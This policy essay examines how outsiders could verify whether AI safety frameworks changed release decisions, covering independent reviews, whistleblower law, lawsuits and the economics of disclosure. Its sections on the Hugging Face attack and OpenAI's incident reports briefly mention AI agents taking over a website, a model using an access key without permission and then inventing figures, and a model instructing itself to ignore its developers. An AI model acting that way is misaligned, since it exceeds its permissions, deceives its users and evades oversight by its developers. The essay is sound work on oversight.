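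Reviewers should read documents before they conduct interviews. One reader could receive only the documents from before each test result and describe the launch they indicate, including its date, users and safeguards. A second reader would then compare that description with what Halden did. Because the first reader would not know the outcome, they could not adjust the baseline to suit it. The first reader should not be a language model made by the company under review. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of its transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing. A year of release decisions should produce few enough documents for people to read the important ones themselves.

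The reviewer would then interview the participants separately, using the documents to test their memories. The reviewer should include people who lost the argument and people who have since left the company. Former employees no longer depend on Halden for promotion, although some may hold its shares or have a grievance. When accounts conflict, the reviewer should report the disagreement instead of choosing the neater version.

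Whoever leads the review should not have written the framework or have a stake in its reputation. Such reviewers are hard to find in so small a field. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic wants reviewers with no shares in the company or other close ties to it. But many of its employees belong to the same social circles as the staff of AI safety non-profits, and could become major donors to them. He expects government agencies to be reluctant to comment publicly on individual companies. METR already has a team at Anthropic, but it also helped to invent this kind of policy. An accident investigator or a business historian might know less about AI but be better placed to judge whether the idea had worked. If Halden gave the reviewer a contract for several years that it could not cancel, the reviewer would worry less about not being invited back.

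Finally, the reviewer should record effects on safeguards separately from effects on release. Suppose Halden made 24 decisions in the year, and the framework's requirements applied to 12 of them. The reviewer finds that the framework changed only the safeguards in five cases, both the safeguards and the release date in two, and nothing in four. The evidence on the last case is too thin to judge. The framework changed the safeguards in seven of the 12 cases (58%) but the release date in only two (17%). If it also changed both in the unclear case, the figures would rise to 67% and 25%.

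Halden could accurately describe the two delays in a blog post and still not mention that ten other decisions had fallen under the framework without any confirmed delay. The contract should therefore guarantee the reviewer's right to publish the totals, even if Halden may redact the details of every case.

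## Whistleblowers, courts and public inquiries

Halden would have to agree to a contract like that, but some evidence reaches outsiders without the developer's agreement, because an employee reports a problem or because a court or government agency demands documents. The company then doesn't control what comes out. But the employee, plaintiff or agency also selects evidence, and most of them are looking for wrongdoing rather than a framework's effect on a decision.

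### An employee's report, step by step

Suppose an engineer on Halden's safety team believes the chief executive broke the company's safety framework by letting the API run without filters. She has several places to take her complaint, because Halden is a large Californian developer that also sells its models in Europe.

An employee could start by reporting a concern inside the company. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible noncompliance. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate their reports and document any correction. The officer was to tell the board about substantial cases, and a complaint about the officer would go to a board member instead.

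At Halden, a report through such a channel might end the waiver and leave a dated document explaining why. Outsiders would see that document only if the company published it or an auditor found it. When Anthropic announced its channel in 2024, commenters pointed out that a company with a weak system could describe it in the same words. One suggested letting an outside auditor read the internal rules and publish a verdict. An Anthropic employee replied that a policy's text matters much less than whether the company upholds it.

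The engineer could also go to California's attorney general. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the waiver may have broken state law as well as Halden's own rules. The act protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company violated it or that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property in a single incident. She may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate.

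Halden cannot legally punish her for this or use a contract to prevent it. If it dismisses her and she sues, she must show that her report contributed to the dismissal. Halden must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The law therefore puts the burden of answering this counterfactual question on the side that holds the records. No law places a similar burden on a company that claims its framework changed a launch.

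SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give updates monthly to the person who made the report and quarterly to officers and directors. From 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. The public will therefore learn something about how many employees came forward, but little about any particular decision.

The act's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer qualifies, but Halden's head of sales, who knows most about the abandoned launch date, does not. California's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported a suspected violation to a government agency. Neither law lists outside evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, so an employee who told an evaluator the same facts would have weaker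 protection.

The engineer could use the reporting tool that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025. It accepts anonymous, encrypted reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered such reports since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants who learned of a breach through work, and it requires employers to justify any punishment that follows a report. Member states' laws provide this protection, so someone employed in San Francisco may have trouble relying on it. The Office would find the waiver relevant if the waiver suggested that Halden had failed in its legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

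The United States still has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

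The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, in any role, who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). Grassley has argued that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from speaking, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records.

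### Evidence that involves no violation

Legislators designed these channels to deal with violations and dangers. In Halden's first launch, discussed earlier, the company built its filters for its largest customer and released a well-protected model on time. A product manager might have emails proving that nobody considered the framework, which would be excellent evidence that it had no effect on that launch. But Halden broke no rule and endangered nobody, so she would have nothing to report through them. If she gave the emails to a researcher, Halden could discipline her for breaching confidentiality.

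| Channel | A waiver that breached the framework | A false public claim that the framework caused a delay | Proof that the framework made no difference to a lawful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel like Anthropic's | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if it materially misled people about how the company carries out its framework | No |
| EU AI Office's tool | Yes, if it suggests a breach of the AI Act | Mainly if the company made the same claim to the Office | No |
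| Federal bill, if passed | Only if it broke federal law or left a specific danger or security weakness | Only if it broke a federal law related to AI | No |

A legislature could close the gap with a clause along these lines:

> Anyone who works or has worked for a developer, in any role, may disclose information to the designated authority, or to an assessor the authority has approved, if they reasonably believe it shows whether or how a published safety framework affected a decision to train, use, release, restrict or withhold a model. The information does not have to indicate a danger or a violation.

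The words "in any role" would extend the clause to the sales, finance and product staff who know what the business side wanted. "Whether or how" would let an employee report either that the framework had stopped a launch or that it had been irrelevant. The clause would also have to override confidentiality agreements, or few people would risk using it.

Companies would object that such a clause could protect almost any disclosure about a launch, including commercial plans, and could make managers less willing to argue frankly in writing. Limiting who can receive disclosures would address much of the first objection. The clause would not let an employee post a launch plan online, and the authority could publish its conclusion while keeping the plan confidential. The second objection is harder to answer, because managers could argue by phone instead of in writing.

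### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on commitments between companies to preserve monitorability, which is people's ability to follow a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

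Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that OpenAI had first accused the researchers of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Each gave a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

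Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to the researchers' letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for that access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking material for a press article about AI designs that are harder to monitor.

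On 9 October, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* includes the full statement. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that the company gave no more specific reason.

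Outsiders therefore do not know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it or which written rule applied at the time. The letter describes internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time", which would matter if OpenAI judged earlier conduct by later rules. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a company can find a real breach and punish it more harshly because the employee was troublesome. The best test would be to compare this case with OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches by staff who had not raised concerns. OpenAI's investigation report and the dated policies would also help, but the company says it generally keeps employment matters private.

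One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR in November, though it gives METR much less access than employees have.

The letter concerns working conditions and contains no record of a release decision. It matters to safety frameworks mainly because people who have such evidence may now keep it to themselves. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Even if OpenAI's account is correct, staff who cannot see the evidence may reach the same conclusion as Wang.

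### Earlier accounts of rushed releases

Former employees and anonymous insiders have occasionally described particular launches. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, five months after it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to hurry through the framework's new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and a member of the preparedness team described squeezing the tests into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

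If the account is accurate, OpenAI set the launch date before the results could influence it, which is close to direct evidence that the framework did not affect the timing. It does not prove a breach, because OpenAI completed the tests and rated the model below the level that would have blocked its release. It also does not show what OpenAI would have done with a worse result. A planned party is easy to cancel, and the launch plan from April 2024 would be better evidence of that if it included a later date in case the model failed.

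GPT-4o was also the subject of seven lawsuits that two advocacy groups filed in November 2025 on behalf of people they said chatbots had harmed. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The allegations concern a different danger from the weapons and cyberattacks at the centre of safety frameworks. But if the internal warnings are disclosed in court, their dates and recipients could show how OpenAI handled objections to the launch.

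Other testimony from 2024 is more general. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, said on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him and reports that another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. That makes it easier to believe he was sincere. But an analyst cannot check a general remark about a company's culture against its safety framework, because the remark does not identify a particular launch or a clause of the framework.

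Before the October dismissals, OpenAI had reportedly already dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was unclear what information they were supposed to have leaked.

### What Musk v. OpenAI brought out

Sworn testimony usually deserves more trust than an anonymous quotation, because the other side can question the witness and a witness who lies risks prosecution. In the spring of 2026, witnesses in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI gave sworn accounts of two release decisions.

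Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman, the chief executive, once falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports her testimony in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. If she is right, Altman wanted a way around the review, which suggests that it could block a release, though he may only have wanted to save time.

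To learn whether the review affected the launch, an analyst would also need to know whether the model skipped the review, what the legal department wrote, and what the reviewers decided if they saw the model. Murati now runs a rival company, and the disagreement was partly about what someone said in conversation. The legal department's messages from that week would be more reliable than anyone's memory, although OpenAI could claim privilege over them.

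In the second account, former board member Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year before it had a Preparedness Framework, so her testimony could help establish how the company made release decisions without one, a baseline that outsiders usually lack.

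The legal claim determined most of what the trial revealed. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so his lawyers concentrated on the company's structure and finances and on Altman's honesty. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the company's governance, uses evidence from the case to describe OpenAI's contracts with firms in which its leaders hold personal stakes. Musk's lawyers could probably have used the same legal power to obtain launch plans and review minutes if he had needed them to win.

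The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It did not need to decide whether Murati's account of the safety review was accurate.

Companies can use the same legal tools against their critics. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group that had helped draft SB 53, for information about its funders and any contact with Musk. Encode's Nathan Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its dispute with Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Whatever the motive, people who speak to advocacy groups have reason to worry that a court could later order those groups to hand over the correspondence.

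### The 2025 agreement with California

In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that let it restructure as a for-profit company under the control of its non-profit foundation. The foundation has to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the same restructuring, said the committee could require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would have allowed the release.

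This power makes the framework's effect harder to isolate. If the committee stopped a model below every threshold, the halt would be due to the foundation's oversight and the agreement behind it. A record of the halt would therefore have to include which authority the committee had used.

So far, the agreement has mainly produced changes that outsiders can check from public announcements. OpenAI had a year to add one director who served only on the foundation's board, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* counts only two such directors among eleven and expresses doubt that the board can put safety ahead of investors. The board's composition gives some indication of who might resist a launch but doesn't show whether anyone did. The agreement has not made any record of a release decision public.

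### California's lawsuit and the other inquiries

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and later served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models.

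On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke California's unfair competition law. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

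No court has tested these claims. But if the state's description is fair, even a legal demand had not produced internal records after about six weeks, and only a judge can decide how much OpenAI must hand over.

The suit could still produce evidence on a go/no-go decision. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them. In discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand relevant documents, the state could ask for the messages in which managers made that choice and for any mention of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could ask the judge to seal these documents, and a settlement might end the case before they became public.

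Several other states are investigating or suing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states had jointly demanded information about the Hugging Face breach. At least eight states had already sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Some of these cases may depend on what staff warned about before a product came out, so they could produce records about the release even though they have little to do with catastrophic risks.

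The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, served formal demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *OpenAI Report Card* says the demands cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The Commission's inquiry is the only one of these known to have compelled documents from Anthropic, whose safety policy is the most detailed and most closely studied. Federal law generally keeps such material confidential during an investigation, so the public may see only what the Commission puts in a complaint or settlement.

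Congress could hold its own hearings and publish what it obtains. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Ed Markey suggested they would issue many subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, but they do not take control until January.

| Source | What has come out by early December 2026 | Record of a release decision? |
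|---|---|---|
| Insiders' accounts of GPT-4o | Claims that leaders fixed the date and staff rushed the tests | Recollections only |
| Letter from the three researchers | Disputed reasons for their dismissal | No |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Sworn accounts of an alleged attempt to skip a safety review and of ChatGPT's launch | In part: testimony, but no full set of plans and minutes |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Changes to the foundation's board | No |
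| California's investigation and lawsuit | Allegations, and a dispute over what OpenAI has handed over | No; the suit may reach a decision to continue testing |
| Federal Trade Commission's demands | Subjects of the demands | No |
| Congressional inquiries | Promises of subpoenas from incoming leaders | No |

### Why leaks and lawsuits mostly reveal failures

Employees have little reason to risk their jobs to reveal that a framework stopped a dangerous launch. Lawsuits and criminal investigations begin after something has gone wrong. Evidence from these sources will therefore make frameworks look weaker than they are.

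Suppose that frameworks changed 20 release decisions across the industry and failed to change another 20 that they should have. Each failure has a 20% chance of becoming public through a leak or a lawsuit, and each success has a 2% chance. On average, outsiders would hear of four failures and 0.4 successes, a ratio of ten to one, although the true numbers are equal. There is about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that they would hear of no successes. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a public record full of failures is compatible with frameworks that work half the time.

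Dated messages could still prove that, in a particular case, Halden's managers knew a clause applied and ignored it, however the messages became public. But counting such cases would not measure how often frameworks fail.

Lawsuits have one advantage over leaks, which is that they also give the defendant a reason to produce evidence. A company accused of putting growth before safety could respond with minutes showing that it stopped a launch because of its framework. It would pick its best example, but the other side could then demand the records of every comparable decision.

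## Why developers rarely publish costly choices

A company can produce minutes like these without waiting for a lawsuit. If Halden's framework delayed a launch and cost the company $1.5 million in sales, Halden could publish the log entry the next day, which would give regulators, customers and job applicants reason to trust it more. Yet none of the developers that announced delays or restrictions in 2026 published the plan it gave up, the clause that blocked that plan and the record of the decision.

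### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies with favourable evidence will publish it if others can check it and publishing costs little. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that customers treat all silent companies alike, so the best of them gains by publishing. Its disclosure lowers the average quality of the companies still silent, which gives the next best a reason to publish too. Economists call this process unraveling.

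Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 report their grades, an employer will expect a silent student to have about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 therefore does better by reporting. Once they do, the employer's estimate for a silent student falls to 2.45, and more students report. This continues until the employer assumes that any silent student has the lowest average.

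By the same argument, outsiders should conclude that a developer with no published overrides has none worth publishing. In the earlier example with odds, silence was only weak evidence that a developer had no overrides, but that example assumed that companies publish just one real override in ten. Grossman and Milgrom's argument makes that assumption seem strange, since a company with good evidence should want to publish it.

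### What changes when publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia replied in 1983 that even a moderate cost of disclosure stops the unraveling partway. A company might have to pay someone to verify the evidence, or the evidence might help its competitors.

Suppose every developer has a file showing how far its framework changed its decisions. The trust that each file would earn is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing costs 0.2 on the same scale. A developer publishes if the value of its file, minus the cost, is more than the trust it would get by staying silent. Let *T* be the value at which it makes no difference and *c* the cost. The silent developers' files then lie between 0 and *T*, and an audience that reasons correctly gives them the average, *T* ÷ 2:

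T − c = T ÷ 2, so T = 2c

If publishing costs 0.2, only developers with files worth more than 0.4 publish. A developer with a file worth 0.5 gets 0.3 after the cost, compared with 0.2 for staying silent, while one with a file worth 0.3 would get only 0.1 by publishing. If publishing costs 0.5, nobody publishes, because even a developer with a perfect file would get only 0.5, which is the value the audience assumes for every file when all developers are silent.

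Ronald Dye suggested another obstacle in 1985, which is that the audience may not know whether a company has any evidence. A developer whose framework never came into conflict with a launch has no file, and it can't easily prove that. If the audience gives such developers the average value of 0.5, those with weak files can hide among them. The next table combines the two ideas by supposing that half of all developers have no file:

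| Cost of publishing | Share that publish if every developer has a file | Share of file owners that publish if half of developers have none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 59% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.5 | None | None |

Uncertainty about which developers have evidence matters most when the cost of publishing is low. It cannot explain no developer publishing at all, because a developer with very good evidence would still gain by publishing at any cost below 0.5.

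The assumption that every file is equally harmful to the company to publish is doubtful, because a record of a dramatic override probably reveals more about a dangerous model and the company's plans than a record of a small one. Smith cites work by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke a competitor or someone else to harm the company, and companies may then disclose only moderately good news. AI developers could be least willing to publish their most convincing overrides.

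Developers would also be better off as a group if none of them published, although the public would learn less. In the example where every company has a file and a developer loses 0.2 by publishing it, publication shifts trust between developers but leaves the average at 0.5. The 60% that publish each lose 0.2, so the average loss across all developers is 0.12.

### Audiences that trust silence too much

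Unraveling also depends on an audience that is suspicious of silence. Jin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and guessers earned more for more accurate ones.

Senders almost always revealed the highest numbers but often hid lower ones, including some in the middle of the range. Guessers overestimated the hidden numbers, so senders gained by hiding them. These mistakes became less common over many rounds when players learned the true number immediately after each one. Players improved much more slowly when they got only aggregate feedback or no immediate feedback.

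People who judge AI developers rarely get feedback of this kind. If Halden says nothing about a launch, its customers may never learn whether its framework delayed the launch, failed to delay it, or didn't apply. Outsiders also may not think to ask whether Halden has a file, whereas players in the laboratory know that the sender has a number.

### Competing explanations for the silence

The simplest explanation is that developers make few costly choices. Of the decisions they disclosed between April and September 2026, only the two restrictions on Astra were based on a framework threshold. Anthropic's policy now requires a delay in just two unusual situations. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of that policy, wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given amount of pain to the business, and a policy built on that principle should require few costly choices. An auditor could confirm this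 explanation by reading a complete decision log and finding that hardly any proposals had conflicted with a clause of the framework.

A company also has no blocked launch to describe if its staff adjust their plans early to comply with its safety framework. Companies do claim this sort of influence. Anthropic, for example, credited its policy with the development of its classifiers. Old product drafts and budget requests could confirm such influence, but a company has little reason to collect them when nothing seems to have happened.

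Commercial secrecy is the reason with the most direct evidence. On 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms both companies later announced gave evaluators more freedom, at least as written.

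One of Reuters's sources pointed out that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be needed to judge a model's risks. The same is true of the details of an override. Rivals would learn from the record how long they had to launch first, and perhaps that a new training method had worked unusually well. Research on ordinary companies suggests that they guard such details closely. Smith cites studies in which firms redacted contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator, and managers refused to answer questions about amounts, places and times.

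But trade secrets lose their value over time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and has since replaced it several times, so the original launch plan could hardly help a competitor now, yet Anthropic had not published it by early December 2026. Hazardous details are an even weaker reason to withhold a decision. Instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret permanently, but a statement that a clause delayed a launch by 19 days would not help anyone make one. If developers listed their redactions, with a reason and an expiry date for each, readers could tell whether the need for secrecy was the real obstacle, because a company that kept a plan private after every listed reason had expired must have had another motive.

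Fear of lawsuits could be one reason developers stay silent. A convincing override record has to show that somebody at the company thought a model was dangerous and that somebody else wanted to release it anyway. If a later model caused harm, a plaintiff's lawyer could quote both opinions. This risk is plausible, since California's suit against OpenAI already alleges that the company continued testing despite evidence that it could not contain its models. Fear of lawsuits can also keep companies from publishing favourable information, as in a model that Jin and colleagues cite, where a drug company stays silent about health risks because it might be sued and is then discouraged from publishing good news too.

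A company may even avoid creating the evidence. Jin and colleagues also cite a theory that sellers sometimes choose not to test their products because customers might later ask for the results. Halden's lawyers could advise against keeping a decision log for the same reason. Their written advice would confirm that legal risk was the reason, but it would probably be legally privileged. An embedded evaluator might learn more by asking the safety staff whether they proposed a log and who rejected it.

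Fear of investors' reactions is a less convincing reason for silence, at least about risk in general. Financial Express reports that in September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety." Anthropic told the securities regulator in November that it had met its automated-research threshold. Neither disclosure described a case of the safety framework costing the company revenue. Such a case might worry investors more, though other readers might welcome it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers non-disclosure by firms that are unsure what their audience wants, and a developer trying to please both investors and regulators is in a similar position. Drafts of a share prospectus would be revealing if an early version mentioned an override and bankers or executives asked to remove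 it.

A published sacrifice may also make later silence harder to explain. Jin and colleagues cite work by Michael Grubb in which companies withhold even good news for this reason. If Halden published an override in October and nothing after its next launch, journalists would ask whether the framework had failed or the model had been harmless. A developer worried about this would have reason to describe its sacrifices as voluntary. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview and again when it delayed its next model, but both descriptions may simply have been accurate. An internal memo that recommended against publication because people would expect another disclosure next time would be much better evidence of this worry.

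Finally, a company may expect readers to dismiss its account as marketing. The theory of unraveling assumes that anyone can check the evidence, but no outside body yet certifies overrides. Halden could make its claim more credible by publishing more of the file, but that would also reveal more of its plans. A log entry would also be easier to believe if it included unflattering facts, such as the waiver for the API, along with the October delay.

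Researchers could test this explanation without any records from developers. They could show people an account of a delayed launch, either alone, with the dated plan, or with an auditor's confirmation, and ask how much they trusted the company. If the plan and the confirmation made little difference, developers would be right to think publication pointless. A company's communications staff may have already run such a test, and the results would show what the company expected to gain from publishing.

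A strong reputation could also make publication seem unnecessary, though this explanation does not fit AI developers well. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article cites a finding that top business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Anthropic, however, has built much of its reputation on safety and has published more of its reasoning about its framework than its rivals have.

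### OpenAI's reports on misbehaving models

A scheme OpenAI introduced in September 2026 helps separate these explanations, because it involves facts that most companies would prefer to hide. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company then promised criteria for reporting such cases.

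OpenAI published these on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six incident reports. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, a model looking for a Californian county's earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures when it still could not find them. In another, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in its working summaries to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

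Under the scheme, any employee can flag a case for OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, which place it on one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI can delay releasing details because of legal duties, security or responsible disclosure (giving affected parties time to fix a flaw). Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

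These deadlines are much shorter than the delays in the first batch. OpenAI discovered the six cases between 16 April and 9 August, so it took about five weeks to five months to publish them. One had happened as early as October 2025, months before OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI's staff still decide what to publish, and the company says the first six reports are not a comprehensive account. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

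Even with those limits, the scheme weakens some explanations for developers' silence about their decisions. OpenAI published embarrassing facts while facing possible lawsuits, and it created an expectation of further reports, so fear of legal trouble or of setting a precedent does not always prevent disclosure.

Staying silent about an incident is risky for a developer because outsiders may reveal it, whereas they are unlikely to discover a rejected launch plan. An agent that takes over a website or uploads a file leaves traces on other people's computers, and OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them.

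According to Financial Express, each future report will describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and how far it investigated. It will also give OpenAI's interpretation, any open questions and the company's response. That response could include a pause, but the list does not require OpenAI to say what it had planned before the pause, or whether anyone proposed a stronger response. A reader could therefore learn that a model had concealed its mistakes without learning whether the discovery changed the model's training or release.

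OpenAI could fill much of this gap by adding to the list any training run, internal use or launch that the incident changed, along with the original plan and the relevant framework clause. Its staff would already be collecting the facts and would have a deadline for publishing them. This would not cover decisions prompted by ordinary capability tests, because those tests involve no misbehaviour.

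### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy deals with every reason for silence, and none can produce overrides that never happened:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves mostly unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Secrecy about products and launch dates | Lawsuits, lasting technical hazards and disbelief |
| Confidential deposit with an auditor | Secrecy, technical hazards and disbelief | Lawsuits, because a court may demand the file |
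| Pooled figures across developers | Secrecy and precedents for individual companies | Doubts about a particular company |
| Legal protection for candid records | Lawsuits | Secrecy, precedents and disbelief |

In Verrecchia's model, delaying publication works by lowering its cost. If publishing immediately would cost 0.5, no developer publishes. If waiting a year reduces the cost to 0.2, 60% of them do. But old evidence is less useful, because the company may have new leaders, new models and a new framework. If a year's delay also halves the value of every file, the threshold for publishing is still 0.4 but the best file is worth only 0.5, so 20% of developers publish. The public also learns too late to influence the launch.

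Halden would have to publish every go/no-go decision on a schedule set in advance, for example 12 months after each decision. This would reduce the fear of setting a precedent, since nobody could infer anything from the timing of a particular disclosure.

Halden could prove more without publishing as much by confidentially depositing its dated launch plan, test results and decision log with an auditor. The auditor would then publish a short finding, such as "the framework delayed this launch by about three weeks." This remedy addresses more of the obstacles than the others do, and METR's arrangement at Anthropic already comes close to it. According to CNA, METR called on developers in October to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. An auditor working under those terms could check whether the deposited file was complete.

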